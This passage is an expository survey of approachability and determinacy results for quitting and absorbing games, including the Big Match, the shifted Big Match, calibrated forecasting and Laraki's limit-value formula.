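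Player 2 cannot exclude these sets pathwise either if $c < 1$. Against any fixed strategy of Player 2, Player 1 can quit on the first day when the probability of L exceeds a small number $4\varepsilon$. If such a day comes with probability at least 1/2, Player 1 gets 1 forever with probability above $2\varepsilon$. Otherwise, with probability at least 1/2, no such day comes and the average settles at $1 - 4\varepsilon$ or higher. In both cases, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, Player 2 keeps the realized average below $c$ with probability less than $1 - \varepsilon$.

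Knowing when the game ends can also help Player 1 reach a target realized average. Suppose Player 2 has no choices, and the daily payoff is −1 until Player 1 quits and 1 from the day of quitting onward. In a 100-day game, Player 1 can stay for 50 days and then quit, for a realized average of exactly 0. Without a known end, the long-run average is 1 if Player 1 ever quits and −1 otherwise. Player 1 can still make the expected average 0 at every date by quitting with probability 1/2 on the first day and staying forever otherwise.

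### A target that requires a known end

In other games, a player who doesn't know when the game will end cannot keep even the expected average payoff near the target. The shifted Big Match has the same quitting row as the Big Match, but staying gives a payoff of 0 against L and −1 against R.

| Shifted Big Match | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Quit* | 1* | 0* |
| Stay | 0 | −1 |

The target is {0}. If Player 2 picks L with probability $q$, Player 1 can quit with probability $1-q$, and the expected one-stage payoff is

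$$(1-q)\,q - q\,(1-q) = 0.$$

So Blackwell's condition holds. Flesch and colleagues prove that {0} is weakly approachable, using a strategy that depends on Player 2's past choices and the number of days left.

They also prove that {0} is not uniformly approachable. For every strategy of Player 1, Player 2 has a reply that keeps the long-run expected average at least 1/10 away from 0. To find it, first suppose that Player 2 tosses a fair coin every day, and let $Q$ be the probability that Player 1 ever quits. Player 1 expects 1/2 a day after quitting and −1/2 a day while staying, so the expected average converges to

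$$\frac{Q}{2} - \frac{1-Q}{2} = Q - \frac12.$$

If $Q$ is at most 0.4, this limit is −0.1 or lower, and Player 2 can keep tossing the coin.

If $Q$ is above 0.4, Player 1 quits before some day $D$ with probability at least 0.3 when Player 2 tosses the coin every day until then. Player 2 picks L from day $D$ on. Quitting before day $D$ gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 forever, which contributes at least 0.15 to the long-run expected average. If Player 1 is still playing on day $D$, staying gives a payoff of 0 from then on and quitting gives 1. Neither is negative, and the payoffs received before day $D$ don't affect the limit, so the long-run expected average is at least 0.15.

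We chose the bound 1/10 for convenience. The same argument gives a distance of at least 1/6 if we divide the cases at $Q = 1/3$ instead.

Player 1 has to quit often enough against the coin to offset the losses from staying, but every early quit creates a lasting positive expected payoff. Player 2 can then stop the losses by switching to L. Flesch and colleagues credit Sylvain Sorin with observing, in a short unpublished note from the 1980s, that uniform determinacy fails in variants of the Big Match. Their example follows the idea of that note.

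### Why Player 1 cannot restart

Player 1 has a good strategy for every long known horizon. In an ordinary repeated game, Player 1 could play one of these strategies in blocks, but in the shifted Big Match a single block is enough to make this method fail.

Suppose a strategy for $T$ days keeps the expected average within $\varepsilon$ of 0, and Player 2 tosses a fair coin throughout the block. Let $f$ be the expected share of days on which Player 1 has already quit, counting the quitting day. The expected average is $f - 1/2$, so $f$ is at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Player 1 must therefore have quit by the end of the block with at least that probability. If Player 2 picks L from then on, the long-run expected average is at least

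$$\frac12\left(\frac12-\varepsilon\right) = \frac14 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

whatever Player 1 plans for later blocks.

Player 2 does not even have to switch. Against a fair coin, Player 1 can make the expected average over 100 days exactly 0 by quitting with probability $1/(n+1)$ when $n$ days are left. The gains from quitting then balance the losses from waiting over those 100 days. But the chance of still being in the game afterwards is only 1/101, so in the second block Player 1 has almost certainly quit already and expects about 1/2 a day, with almost no losses from waiting to offset it. After ten blocks the expected average is about 0.45.

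Even where a uniform strategy exists, there may be no strategy that does well in every block of days. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) considers averages over blocks of $n$ days that may start at any date. In the Big Match, Player 1 can secure exactly 1/2 over a block announced in advance by staying until it starts and then using the $n$-day strategy. But no strategy is close to optimal for all long blocks at once.

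Neyman's random sequences show why. For every strategy of Player 1 and every small $p$, they provide a fixed sequence of picks that contains runs of L of every length but keeps the probability that Player 1 quits against L below $3p$. Player 1 gets a payoff of 0 for staying during a run, so the expected average payoff over that run is also below $3p$.

### One-sided and two-sided targets

A player who wants to maximize a payoff needs the average to be at least the value $v$, so the target is the half-line $[v, \infty)$. Every absorbing game with finitely many actions has a uniform value, so Player 1 can approach this target uniformly, in expectation. A two-sided target is harder because Player 1 can also miss it by earning too much.

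The Big Match shows the difference. If Player 1 knows the horizon, the lottery over $T+1$ equally likely quitting plans gives an expected average of exactly 1/2 against every sequence of picks, so {1/2} is weakly approachable. When the horizon is unknown, the counting strategy keeps the expected average from falling far below 1/2, but the average tends to 1 if Player 2 always picks L.

No other strategy can hold the expected average near 1/2 from both sides. Suppose Player 2 always picks L, and let $Q$ be the probability that Player 1 ever quits. The long-run expected average is then $Q$. If $Q$ is at most 1/3, this is at least 1/6 too low. If $Q$ is larger, Player 2 waits until the probability that Player 1 has quit exceeds 1/3 and then tosses a fair coin every day. Player 1 has 1 forever after an early quit and expects 1/2 otherwise, so the long-run expected average is above

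$$\frac13\cdot 1+\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac23.$$

That is at least 1/6 too high. Player 2 has let Player 1's payoff rise, which keeps it away from 1/2 but would be a poor strategy for minimizing it.

In the shifted Big Match, Player 1 can reach either side of the target separately. Quitting on the first day keeps every payoff at 0 or above, and staying forever keeps every payoff at 0 or below, but Player 1 cannot do both. In Blackwell's setting, by contrast, a closed convex set is approachable whenever every half-space that contains it is. Blackwell's strategy depends on this property because it aims at one half-space at a time and switches to another as the average payoff moves, which Player 1 cannot do after quitting.

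### Neither approachable nor excludable

Failing to approach {0} in the shifted Big Match would be less surprising if Player 2 could exclude it. But Player 2 cannot. Suppose Player 2 commits to a strategy, and take any horizon $n$. Let $q_1$ be the probability of L on the first day and $\bar q_n$ the expected share of L's over the $n$ days if Player 1 stays. If Player 1 quits on the first day with probability $p$ and otherwise stays throughout, the expected average is

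$$p\,q_1-(1-p)(1-\bar q_n).$$

At $p = 0$ this is zero or negative, and at $p = 1$ it is zero or positive, so some $p$ in between makes it 0. So Player 2 has no strategy that keeps the expected average a fixed distance from 0, even for a single known horizon.

So {0} is neither uniformly approachable nor uniformly excludable. Uniform determinacy therefore fails, even though the target is one point and the payoff is a single number. Each player can defeat any strategy the other commits to. Player 2's reply above depends on when Player 1 is likely to quit, and Player 1's reply depends on how often Player 2 will pick L.

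Half-spaces remain determined in expectation. Whether the expected average payoff lies in a half-space depends only on the payoff's component in one direction. That component is the payoff of an ordinary absorbing game, which has a uniform value. Player 1 can approach the half-space if this value is high enough, and Player 2 can exclude it otherwise.

Hidden information can cause a similar failure without any quitting. Perchet studies repeated games in which Player 1 sees only random signals of Player 2's actions. In these games, too, every half-space is either approachable or excludable, but some convex sets are neither. Some of those sets are also neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable, so determinacy fails even when Player 1 knows the horizon.

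A published result related to Sorin's remark combines quitting with hidden information. *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)* (Sorin, 1984) studies a game with two possible payoff tables. A referee draws one of them and tells only Player 1, who is also the only player able to quit. Player 2 tries to keep the payoff low. The values of the $n$-day games converge as $n$ grows, and Player 1 can guarantee the limit even when the game has no known end. In that case, Player 2 can hold the payoff down only to the value of the one-day game, so the endless game has no value if the one-day value is higher than the limit.

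In Sorin's proof, Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy and replies by waiting for a day when the quitting part of the one-day payoff is almost as high as it will ever be. Player 1 then plays the optimal mix for the one-day game once and, if still in the game, stays forever.

Approaching a set uniformly is also difficult because the target for the rest of the game can change whenever Player 1 risks quitting. In the shifted Big Match, suppose Player 1 quits on the first day with probability 0.1. If Player 2 picks L that day, the possible quit adds 0.1 to the long-run expected average. To bring the total back to 0, Player 1 must average −1/9 if play continues. If Player 2 picks R, the target for continued play is still 0. Flesch and colleagues describe the same effect from Player 2's side and conclude that a description of uniformly approachable sets would have to be recursive. Whether Player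 1 can approach one set depends on whether Player 1 can approach a family of other sets from the next day on.

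## Games that only one player can end

Suppose only Player 1 can quit and the horizon is known. Flesch and colleagues proved that Player 1 can then approach a closed convex set $C$ (weak approachability) exactly when $C$ satisfies Blackwell's condition, with the starred payoffs treated like any others. If only Player 2 can quit, the condition is too weak, because Player 1 must also be prepared for Player 2 to end the game at any stage.

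### When only Player 1 can quit

The condition is necessary for the same reason as in an ordinary repeated game. If it fails at some mixed action $y_0$, Player 2 can play $y_0$ every day. Quitting does not help Player 1, because Player 2's column on the quitting day is still a fresh draw from $y_0$. The expected frozen payoff is therefore in the same convex set as the other expected payoffs, and that set lies a fixed distance from $C$.

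For the converse, split Player 1's mixed action into a mixture $x$ of non-quitting actions, a mixture $x^*$ of quitting actions, and the probability $\gamma$ of quitting. Blackwell's condition then requires that for every $y$ there are $x$, $x^*$ and $\gamma$ with

$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x,y)+\gamma\,g(x^*,y)\in C.$$

Quitting with probability $\gamma$ every day would be a mistake, as the even mix in the Big Match showed. In a long game, $\gamma$ has to be the share of the total payoff that comes from quitting. On day $t$ of a game of $T$ days, quitting fixes the payoff for $T-t+1$ days, while staying settles only one. If Player 1 quits with probability $p_t$, the two outcomes have weights $p_t(T-t+1)$ and $1-p_t$. These are in the ratio $\gamma$ to $1-\gamma$ when

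$$p_t=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(T-t+1)+\gamma}.$$

With $T=100$ and $\gamma=1/2$, Player 1 quits with probability 1/101 on the first day and 1/2 on the last. This is the strategy that secures 1/2 in the Big Match with a known end. Other values of $\gamma$ give different quitting probabilities.

| Quitting share $\gamma$ | Day 1 | Day 51 | Day 91 | Day 100 | Chance of staying through day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
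| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.286 | 0.8 | 0.07 |

Flesch and colleagues give the rule for any weighting of the days. $T-t+1$ is replaced by the total weight of the remaining days, including today, divided by today's weight. With discounting at rate $\lambda$, this ratio is always $1/\lambda$, so the quitting probability is constant. For $\gamma = 1/2$, that probability is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as in the discounted Big Match.

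If Player 2 used the same $y$ every day and Player 1 knew it, the schedule would put the expected average exactly in $C$. But Player 2 can change $y$ daily without announcing it, so Player 1 has to respond to a forecast of $y$.

### Calibrated forecasts

Each day, Player 1 forecasts Player 2's mixed action and responds as if the forecast were correct. The forecasts can be wrong on any given day, but they have to be calibrated.

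The standard example, which Perchet also uses, is a meteorologist who announces the chance of rain each day as 0, 10, 20 percent and so on. The forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast the meteorologist uses often. Because the forecasts are ten points apart, "about 30 percent" means between 25 and 35 percent.

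In the game, the possible forecasts $y_1,\dots,y_K$ form a grid fine enough that every mixed action of Player 2 lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Let $W_k$ be the share of days on which Player 1 forecasts $y_k$, and $\bar y_k$ the frequencies of Player 2's actions on those days. Calibration means that

$$\max_k\; W_k\,\big(\|\bar y_k-y_k\|-\varepsilon\big)_+\;\to\;0,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A forecast may miss by more than $\varepsilon$ only if Player 1 seldom makes it.

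Matching the overall frequencies is much easier. Player 1 can do it by forecasting that Player 2 will repeat yesterday's pick, which was enough to approach the diagonal in the guessing game. But if Player 2 alternates between L and R, Player 2 picks R every time Player 1 forecasts "L for certain".

Oakes and Dawid proved that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every opponent. Player 2 can work out the forecast in advance, then pick L whenever the forecast gives L a probability below 1/2 and R otherwise. On days with a forecast of 30 percent for L, Player 2 would pick L every time. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the opponent does. This helps Player 1, who knows nothing about Player 2's plans. Perchet notes that some researchers nevertheless count it as a negative result, because a meteorologist who knows nothing about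 the weather can pass the same test as an expert.

Blackwell's theorem yields such a forecaster. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* presents calibration as a straightforward consequence of approachability, and *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (2011) uses a construction with one coordinate for every pair of grid points $(y_l, y_k)$. On a day when Player 1 forecasts $y_l$, this coordinate is

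$$\|j-y_l\|^2-\|j-y_k\|^2,$$

where $j$ is Player 2's actual pick, written as a mixed action that gives it probability 1. On other days the coordinate is 0. The target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. If the average reaches it, the frequencies on the days with forecast $y_l$ are at least as close to $y_l$ as to any other grid point.

To check the response form, suppose Player 1 knows that Player 2 is drawing from $y$. The expected squared distance from the pick to $y_k$ is $\|y-y_k\|^2$ plus a variance that is the same for all $k$. So if Player 1 forecasts the grid point nearest to $y$, no coordinate is positive in expectation. Blackwell's theorem then gives a strategy that doesn't require knowing $y$.

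Blackwell's theorem applies to the forecasts because none is irreversible. A forecaster who has predicted L too often can predict it less often later. *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (2011) also builds approachability strategies on calibrated forecasts, for games in which Player 1 has only partial information about Player 2's actions.

### Correcting the weights of the days

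Calibration with equal weights is not enough in a quitting game. In the shifted Big Match with target {0}, Player 1 responds to a forecast of probability $q$ for L by giving quitting the share $1-q$. Suppose Player 2 picks L for 50 days and then R for 50 days, and Player 1 forecasts 1/2 every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated with equal weights, since Player 2 picked L on exactly half of the days. But the expected average payoff is about 0.25 instead of 0.

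The error arises because early decisions matter more. Suppose Player 1 is still in the game on day $t$ and responds to the day's forecast with $x$, $x^*$ and $\gamma_t$. If Player 2 picks $j_t$, the day's decision contributes

$$p_t(T-t+1)\,g(x^*,j_t)+(1-p_t)\,g(x,j_t)=\frac{1-p_t}{1-\gamma_t}\Big[\gamma_t\,g(x^*,j_t)+(1-\gamma_t)\,g(x,j_t)\Big]$$

to the expected total payoff. The bracket is what Blackwell's condition controls. To get the day's weight in the expected average, multiply the factor in front of it by the chance that Player 1 has not quit before day $t$ and divide by $T$:

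$$w_t=\frac1T\,(1-p_1)\cdots(1-p_{t-1})\,\frac{1-p_t}{1-\gamma_t}.$$

The weights add up to 1, since together they account for every day's payoff once. If $\gamma_t=1/2$ throughout, they are

$$w_t=\frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

For $T=100$, the first day has a weight of almost 2 percent and the last day only 0.02 percent. The first 50 days together have about 75 percent of the weight, which explains the error in the example. With the correct weights, Player 2 picked L about 75 percent of the time, so a constant forecast of 1/2 was far too low.

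So Flesch and colleagues make the forecasts calibrated with respect to the weights $w_t$. In the definition, $W_k$ becomes the total weight of the days with forecast $y_k$, and $\bar y_k$ becomes the weighted frequencies on those days. A day's weight depends on its forecast through $\gamma_t$, but Player 1 can calculate in advance the weight that each possible forecast would give it. Multiplying a vector by a positive weight does not change the signs of its coordinates, so the response form still holds.

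Now group the days by forecast. If $x_k$, $x_k^*$ and $\gamma_k$ are the response to $y_k$, the expected average payoff is the expected value of

$$\sum_k W_k\Big[\gamma_k\,g(x_k^*,\bar y_k)+(1-\gamma_k)\,g(x_k,\bar y_k)\Big].$$

Player 1 chose the response so that the bracket would lie in $C$ if $\bar y_k$ equaled $y_k$. Calibration makes the two close for every forecast with substantial weight, so the bracket is close to $C$. Since $C$ is convex, the weighted sum is close to $C$ too.

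If the response to a forecast were $\gamma=1$, Player 1 would quit for certain, and that forecast alone would decide the rest of the game. Flesch and colleagues therefore cap $\gamma$ at $1-\eta$ for some small $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=100$, Player 1 quits on the first day with probability at most 0.08. The cap changes the intended payoff only slightly and limits the weight of any day to $1/(\eta T)$, so errors on different days can cancel.

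With payoff vectors of length at most 1 and $J$ actions for Player 2, their bound on the distance from the expected average to $C$ is

$$2\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}+\frac{K\sqrt{8J}}{\eta\sqrt T}.$$

Player 1 can make this as small as desired by setting $\eta=\sqrt\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$ and then requiring a large $T$. This proves the theorem, but the horizons are very long. For two columns and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the grid needs about 100 forecasts, and the last term falls below 0.1 only after 1.6 billion days. Even then, the first two terms add up to 0.3. Flesch and colleagues call their results qualitative and leave the best rate of convergence open.

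### When only Player 2 can quit

A player who cannot quit never has to decide when to stop, but Player 2 can end the game on a day when Player 1's mixed action is a bad one to be stuck with. Let Player 2 have non-quitting actions, with mixtures $y$, and quitting actions $j^*$. The condition of Flesch and colleagues for this case is that for every $y$ Player 1 has a mixed action $x$ with

$$g(x,y)\in C\quad\text{and}\quad g(x,j^*)\in C\ \text{ for every quitting action } j^*.$$

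Player 1 needs a single $x$ that is a good reply to what Player 2 is doing now and would also be acceptable if Player 2 ended the game now.

In the guessing game with the diagonal as the target, the expected payoff $(p,q)$ consists of the two players' probabilities of L. Suppose Player 2 also has a third column that ends the game and pays $(1,1/2)$ if Player 1 guesses L that day and $(0,1/2)$ otherwise. The expected payoff after a quit is $(p,1/2)$, which is on the diagonal only if $p=1/2$. But if Player 2 always picks L, Player 1 can match the frequencies only by guessing L nearly always, so the condition fails. If Player 1 copies Player 2's pick from the day before, he guesses L for certain after an L. If Player 2 quits then, the payoff stays at $(1,1/2)$, about 0.35 away from the diagonal.

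Flesch and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient for uniform approachability. To see that it is sufficient, call a mixed action $x$ safe if $g(x,j^*)$ lies in $C$ for every quitting action $j^*$. The safe mixed actions form a closed convex set. The condition is therefore Blackwell's condition for an ordinary repeated game in which Player 1 may use only safe mixed actions. The minimax theorem still holds under this restriction, so Player 1 can follow Blackwell's strategy using only safe mixed actions.

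As long as Player 2 does not quit, the squared-distance argument works as before. Suppose Player 2 quits after $m$ days of an $n$-day game. The average over those $m$ days has weight $m/n$ in the final average, and the expected frozen payoff lies in $C$. The expected final average is therefore within $m\,d_m/n$ of $C$, where $d_m$ is the distance from $C$ of the average after $m$ days. In expectation, $m^2d_m^2$ grows by at most $M^2$ a day. This holds even if Player 2 uses the history to choose when to quit, so the expected value of $m\,d_m$ at that moment is at most $M\sqrt n$. The same strategy thus keeps the expected average within $M/\sqrt n$ of $C$ for every $n$. Flesch and colleagues use calibrated forecasts instead, because that proof extends to more general games.

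To show that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails at $y_0$, so that no safe mixed action puts the expected payoff against $y_0$ in $C$. If there are no safe mixed actions, Player 2 quits on the first day with whichever action is worst for Player 1. Otherwise, fix a strategy for Player 1 and let Player 2 draw from $y_0$ every day. Let $\bar x_t$ be Player 1's mixed action on day $t$, averaged over all possible histories. The expected payoff on day $t$ is $g(\bar x_t,y_0)$. If Player 2 instead quits on day $t$ with $j^*$, the expected frozen payoff is $g(\bar x_t,j^*)$.

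If $\bar x_t$ stays close to the safe set every day, so does its average over time, because the safe set is convex. The expected average payoff then stays a fixed distance from $C$ without Player 2 quitting. If $\bar x_t$ is not close to the safe set on some day, Player 2 can quit that day with an action whose expected payoff is a fixed distance from $C$. In a long enough game, the days before the quit have little effect on the average payoff. In both cases, Player 1's strategy fails by a margin that does not depend on the strategy.

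Pathwise approachability requires more, because when Player 2 quits, Player 1 gets the payoff of a single row rather than a mixture. Flesch and colleagues show that each row Player 1 uses must be safe by itself, and that for every $y$, some mixture of these safe rows must put the expected payoff in $C$. If no such mixture exists for some $y$, Player 2 can play that $y$ every day. Player 1 then has to use unsafe rows on a fixed share of the days, and Player 2 can quit on a day when Player 1 is likely enough to use one.

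### What a known horizon adds

The proof of necessity relied on many stages remaining after the quit. If Player 1 knows when the game ends, a frozen payoff outside $C$ can bring the average into $C$. Flesch and colleagues show this with a small game in which Player 2 can quit by picking L and Player 1 wants the expected average to be 0.

| Game that Player 2 can end | L* | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1* | $p$ |
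| Bottom | 0* | −1 |

Any positive probability of Top makes the expected payoff after a quit positive, so the only safe mixed action is to play Bottom with certainty. But Bottom gives a payoff of −1 against R. The condition therefore fails for every $p$, and {0} is not uniformly approachable.

With a known horizon and $p=1$, however, Player 1 can hit the target exactly. In a game of 101 days, Player 1 plays Top with probability 0 on the first day, 1/100 on the second, 2/100 on the third and so on, up to 1 on the last day. The expected total is then 0 whichever day Player 2 quits. For example, if Player 2 quits on day 51, Player 1 has lost 25.5 points in expectation over the first 50 days. Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 on day 51, so the frozen payoff is worth 1/2 in expectation on each of the remaining 51 days, which adds up to 25.5 points. If Player 2 never quits, Player 1 makes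 up the loss from the first half in the second, when Top is the more likely row.

The strategy depends on the deadline. If the game lasted 10,000 days instead and Player 2 quit on day 51, the expected average would be almost 1/2.

The general case is easier in continuous time. Let the game run from time 0 to time 1, and let $\xi(t)$ be the probability of Top at time $t$. While Player 2 picks R, the payoff accrues at rate $p\,\xi-(1-\xi)$. If Player 2 quits at time $t$, the expected payoff is $\xi(t)$ for the remaining time $1-t$. Player 1 wants the total to be 0 for every possible quitting time:

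$$\int_0^t\big[(p+1)\,\xi(s)-1\big]\,ds+(1-t)\,\xi(t)=0\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Setting $t=0$ gives $\xi(0)=0$. Differentiating gives

$$(p+1)\,\xi(t)-1-\xi(t)+(1-t)\,\xi'(t)=0,\quad\text{or}\quad(1-t)\,\xi'(t)=1-p\,\xi(t).$$

To solve this for $p>0$, put $u=1-p\,\xi$. Then $u'=-p\,u/(1-t)$ and $u(0)=1$, so $u=(1-t)^p$ and

$$\xi(t)=\frac{1-(1-t)^p}{p}.$$

For $p=1$ the solution is $\xi(t)=t$, the steady increase of the 101-day strategy. For $p=2$ it is $t-t^2/2$, which rises to only 1/2 because Top now earns 2 against R, so Player 1 needs to play Top less often. Whenever $p\ge1$, the solution stays between 0 and 1, so Player 1 can use it to choose a probability for each day of a long game, with an error that vanishes as the horizon grows. So {0} is weakly approachable for every $p\ge1$, even though it violates the condition for uniform approachability. Because {0} is weakly approachable,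 Player 2 cannot exclude it uniformly. Uniform determinacy therefore fails in games that only Player 2 can end, as it does in the shifted Big Match.

For $p$ below 1, $\xi$ reaches 1 before the game ends, at $t=1-(1-p)^{1/p}$. With $p=1/2$ this happens at $t=3/4$. After that, the formula gives probabilities above 1. The equation has no other solution, and Flesch and colleagues prove that every weakly approachable target must have a solution that is valid at almost every $t$. So {0} is not weakly approachable for these values of $p$.

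### When Player 1 runs out of probability

At $p=0$, the table has the same four numbers as the shifted Big Match, but the star has moved from the top row to the left column. Top now earns nothing against R, so Player 1 cannot recover past losses unless Player 2 quits. The equation becomes $(1-t)\,\xi'(t)=1$, with the solution

$$\xi(t)=-\ln(1-t),$$

which passes 1 at $t=1-1/e$, about 63 percent of the way through.

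In a 100-day game, Player 1 can keep the total at 0 whichever day Player 2 quits only by playing Top with probability 0 on the first day, 1/99 on the second, 1/99 + 1/98 on the third and so on. By day 64 the required probability is slightly above 1. Player 1 is then about 37 points behind with 37 days left. If Player 2 quits that day, playing Top for certain just about makes up the loss. If Player 2 keeps picking R, Player 1 can at best avoid losing more points, and the average ends near −0.37, or about $-1/e$.

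Player 1 can reduce the worst error by accepting a small one in the other direction from the start. Flesch and colleagues analyze this for discounted payoffs. If Player 1 tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$, the probability of Top can be at most $\varepsilon$ on the first day, since Player 2 might quit immediately. Player 1 loses something on each further day of R, which allows a higher probability the next day. The probability of Top can rise by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ a day. Raising it as fast as possible is Player 1's best plan against an opponent who never quits.

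Take $\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1/(2e)$, about 0.18. Player 1 starts by playing Top with probability 0.18 and can play it for certain from day 82. If Player 2 never quits, the expected discounted payoff is about −0.26, which is outside the tolerance. Flesch and colleagues prove that, at every low enough discount rate, Player 2 has a reply to any strategy of Player 1 that puts the expected discounted payoff more than $1/(2e)$ away from 0.

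The constant is convenient but not the best possible. As the discount rate goes to zero, the plan with tolerance $\varepsilon$ earns $\varepsilon-e^{\varepsilon-1}$ against an opponent who never quits. Player 1 stays within the tolerance if this payoff is at least $-\varepsilon$, which holds when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.23 or more.

### Is every convex set weakly determined?

When only Player 1 can quit, every convex set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable (weak determinacy). Flesch and colleagues left open whether this also holds when only Player 2 can quit. They suggested an approach similar to Vieille's in *Weak Approachability*, which would replace the repeated game with a differential game, a game played in continuous time. Player 1 would choose a path of mixed actions, and Player 2 would choose a path of non-quitting actions, a time to quit and a mixture of quitting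 actions. The payoff would be the distance from the final average to $C$. Weak determinacy would follow if this game had a value, but they also left open whether it does. Later work by Kwon and colleagues on absorbing games instead seeks near-optimal play when the payoff is a single number.

However, the game with $p=0$ is not weakly determined. The target {0} is not weakly approachable there, and Player 2 cannot exclude it either, for the same reason as in the shifted Big Match. Always playing Top keeps every payoff at or above 0, and always playing Bottom keeps every payoff at or below 0. Against any strategy that Player 2 commits to, Player 1 can therefore randomize between the two before the first day, with probabilities that make the expected average payoff exactly 0. For example, if Player 2 plans to quit halfway through the game, Top earns 1/2 on average and Bottom earns −1/2, so Player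 1 chooses each with probability 1/2.

So {0} is neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable under the definitions of Flesch and colleagues. The same argument works for every $p$ in $[0,1)$. The proposed differential game also has no value at $p=0$, because the result depends on who commits first. If Player 1 commits to a path first, Player 2 can choose a quitting time that keeps the average at least about 0.23 away from 0, but if Player 2 commits to a quitting time first, Player 1 can reduce the distance to 0.

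## Games that either player can end

When both players can quit, Player 1 must decide how often to risk ending the game while also preparing for Player 2 to end it. Flesch and colleagues call these games generalized quitting games. Each player may have any number of quitting actions, and the first time either player uses one, it fixes the payoff from then on. For this class, they found a condition that guarantees weak approachability, and a less demanding condition whose failure lets Player 2 exclude the target. Both conditions use a description of rare quitting from the theory of games whose payoff is a single number.

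### How to describe rare quitting

In the discounted Big Match, Player 1's optimal strategy is to quit each day with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This probability goes to 0 as $\lambda$ does, so the optimal mixed action tends to "stay". But staying forever guarantees nothing, because the limit drops the small probability of quitting that the strategy depends on. Quitting with a fixed positive probability also guarantees nothing.

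*Explicit formulas for repeated games with absorbing states* (Laraki, 2010) gives a formula for long play that accounts separately for rarely used actions. It describes Player 1's behavior by a pair $(x,\alpha)$, where $x$ is a mixed action and $\alpha$ is a measure that assigns each action a nonnegative number. These numbers need not add up to 1. At discount rate $\lambda$, Player 1 uses action $i$ with probability proportional to $x_i+\lambda\alpha_i$. A discounted game effectively lasts about $1/\lambda$ days, so an action with $x_i=0$ and $\alpha_i=3$ would be used about three times if nobody quit. A pair $(y,\beta)$ describes Player 2 in the same way.

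To find the payoff, let $p^*(x,y)$ be the probability that play ends on a given day, and let $g^*(x,y)$ be the expected frozen payoff, with 0 in place of the payoff if play goes on. If both players use the same mixed actions every day, the discounted payoff $r$ satisfies

$$r=\lambda g(x,y)+(1-\lambda)\big[(1-p^*(x,y))\,r+g^*(x,y)\big],$$

because play either ends today or starts afresh tomorrow. Sorin and Vigeral, in *Existence of the Limit Value of Two Person Zero-Sum Discounted Repeated Games*, solve this for $r$:

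$$r=\frac{\lambda g(x,y)+(1-\lambda)g^*(x,y)}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)p^*(x,y)}.$$

Now suppose that $x$ and $y$ never quit, and add the rare actions. The daily chance that play ends is then about $\lambda\,[p^*(\alpha,y)+p^*(x,\beta)]$. Both players' rare actions come up on the same day with a probability of order $\lambda^2$, which we can ignore. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ go to 0 gives

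$$R=\frac{g(x,y)+g^*(\alpha,y)+g^*(x,\beta)}{1+p^*(\alpha,y)+p^*(x,\beta)}.$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the daily payoff of ordinary play, $p^*(\alpha,y)$ is the sum of $\alpha_i y_j over all pairs of actions that end the game, and $g^*(\alpha,y)$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the payoff $g(i,j)$. The terms with $\alpha$ account for Player 1's rare quitting, and those with $\beta$ account for Player 2's. The denominator gives each part's weight in the total, with ordinary play at weight 1.

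In the Big Match, let Player 1 stay and give Quit the measure $a$, and let Player 2 pick L with probability $q$. Then $g(x,y)=1-q$, $g^*(\alpha,y)=aq$ and $p^*(\alpha,y)=a$. The terms with $\beta$ are 0, because Player 2 cannot end the game while Player 1 stays. So

$$R=\frac{1-q+aq}{1+a},$$

which is $a/(1+a)$ against L and $1/(1+a)$ against R. With $a=3$, Player 1 would get 3/4 against L but only 1/4 against R. The best guarantee is 1/2, at $a=1$, and the corresponding quitting probability is exactly $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

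Laraki's formula gives the limit of the discounted values for every absorbing game with finitely many actions. Few classes of stochastic games have such an explicit formula, which is why Flesch and colleagues chose absorbing games to study vector payoffs.

Sorin and Vigeral found a related formula that needs no measures. It turns the long game into a single-round game whose payoff is the median of three numbers: the daily payoff $g(x,y)$, the highest average frozen payoff Player 1 could get by ending play against $y$, and the lowest one Player 2 could impose by ending play against $x$. In the Big Match, if Player 1 stays, the first two are $1-q$ and $q$, and the third counts as infinite because Player 2 cannot end the game. The median is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is at least 1/2. If Player 1 quits with positive probability, Player 2 can make the median 0 by picking R.

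### Who commits before whom

With vector payoffs, $R$ is a vector, and Player 1 wants it to lie in $C$. Blackwell's condition lets Player 1 choose $x$ after seeing $y$. Flesch and colleagues must also specify when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen, and they study three orders. The names in the table are for convenience.

| Condition | Order of choice | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $y$, then $x$ and $\alpha$, then $\beta$ | $\max_y\min_x\inf_\alpha\sup_\beta d(R,C)=0$ |
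| Intermediate | $y$, then $x$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$ | $\max_y\min_x\sup_\beta\inf_\alpha d(R,C)=0$ |
| Lenient | $y$ and $\beta$, then $x$ and $\alpha$ | $\max_y\sup_\beta\min_x\inf_\alpha d(R,C)=0$ |

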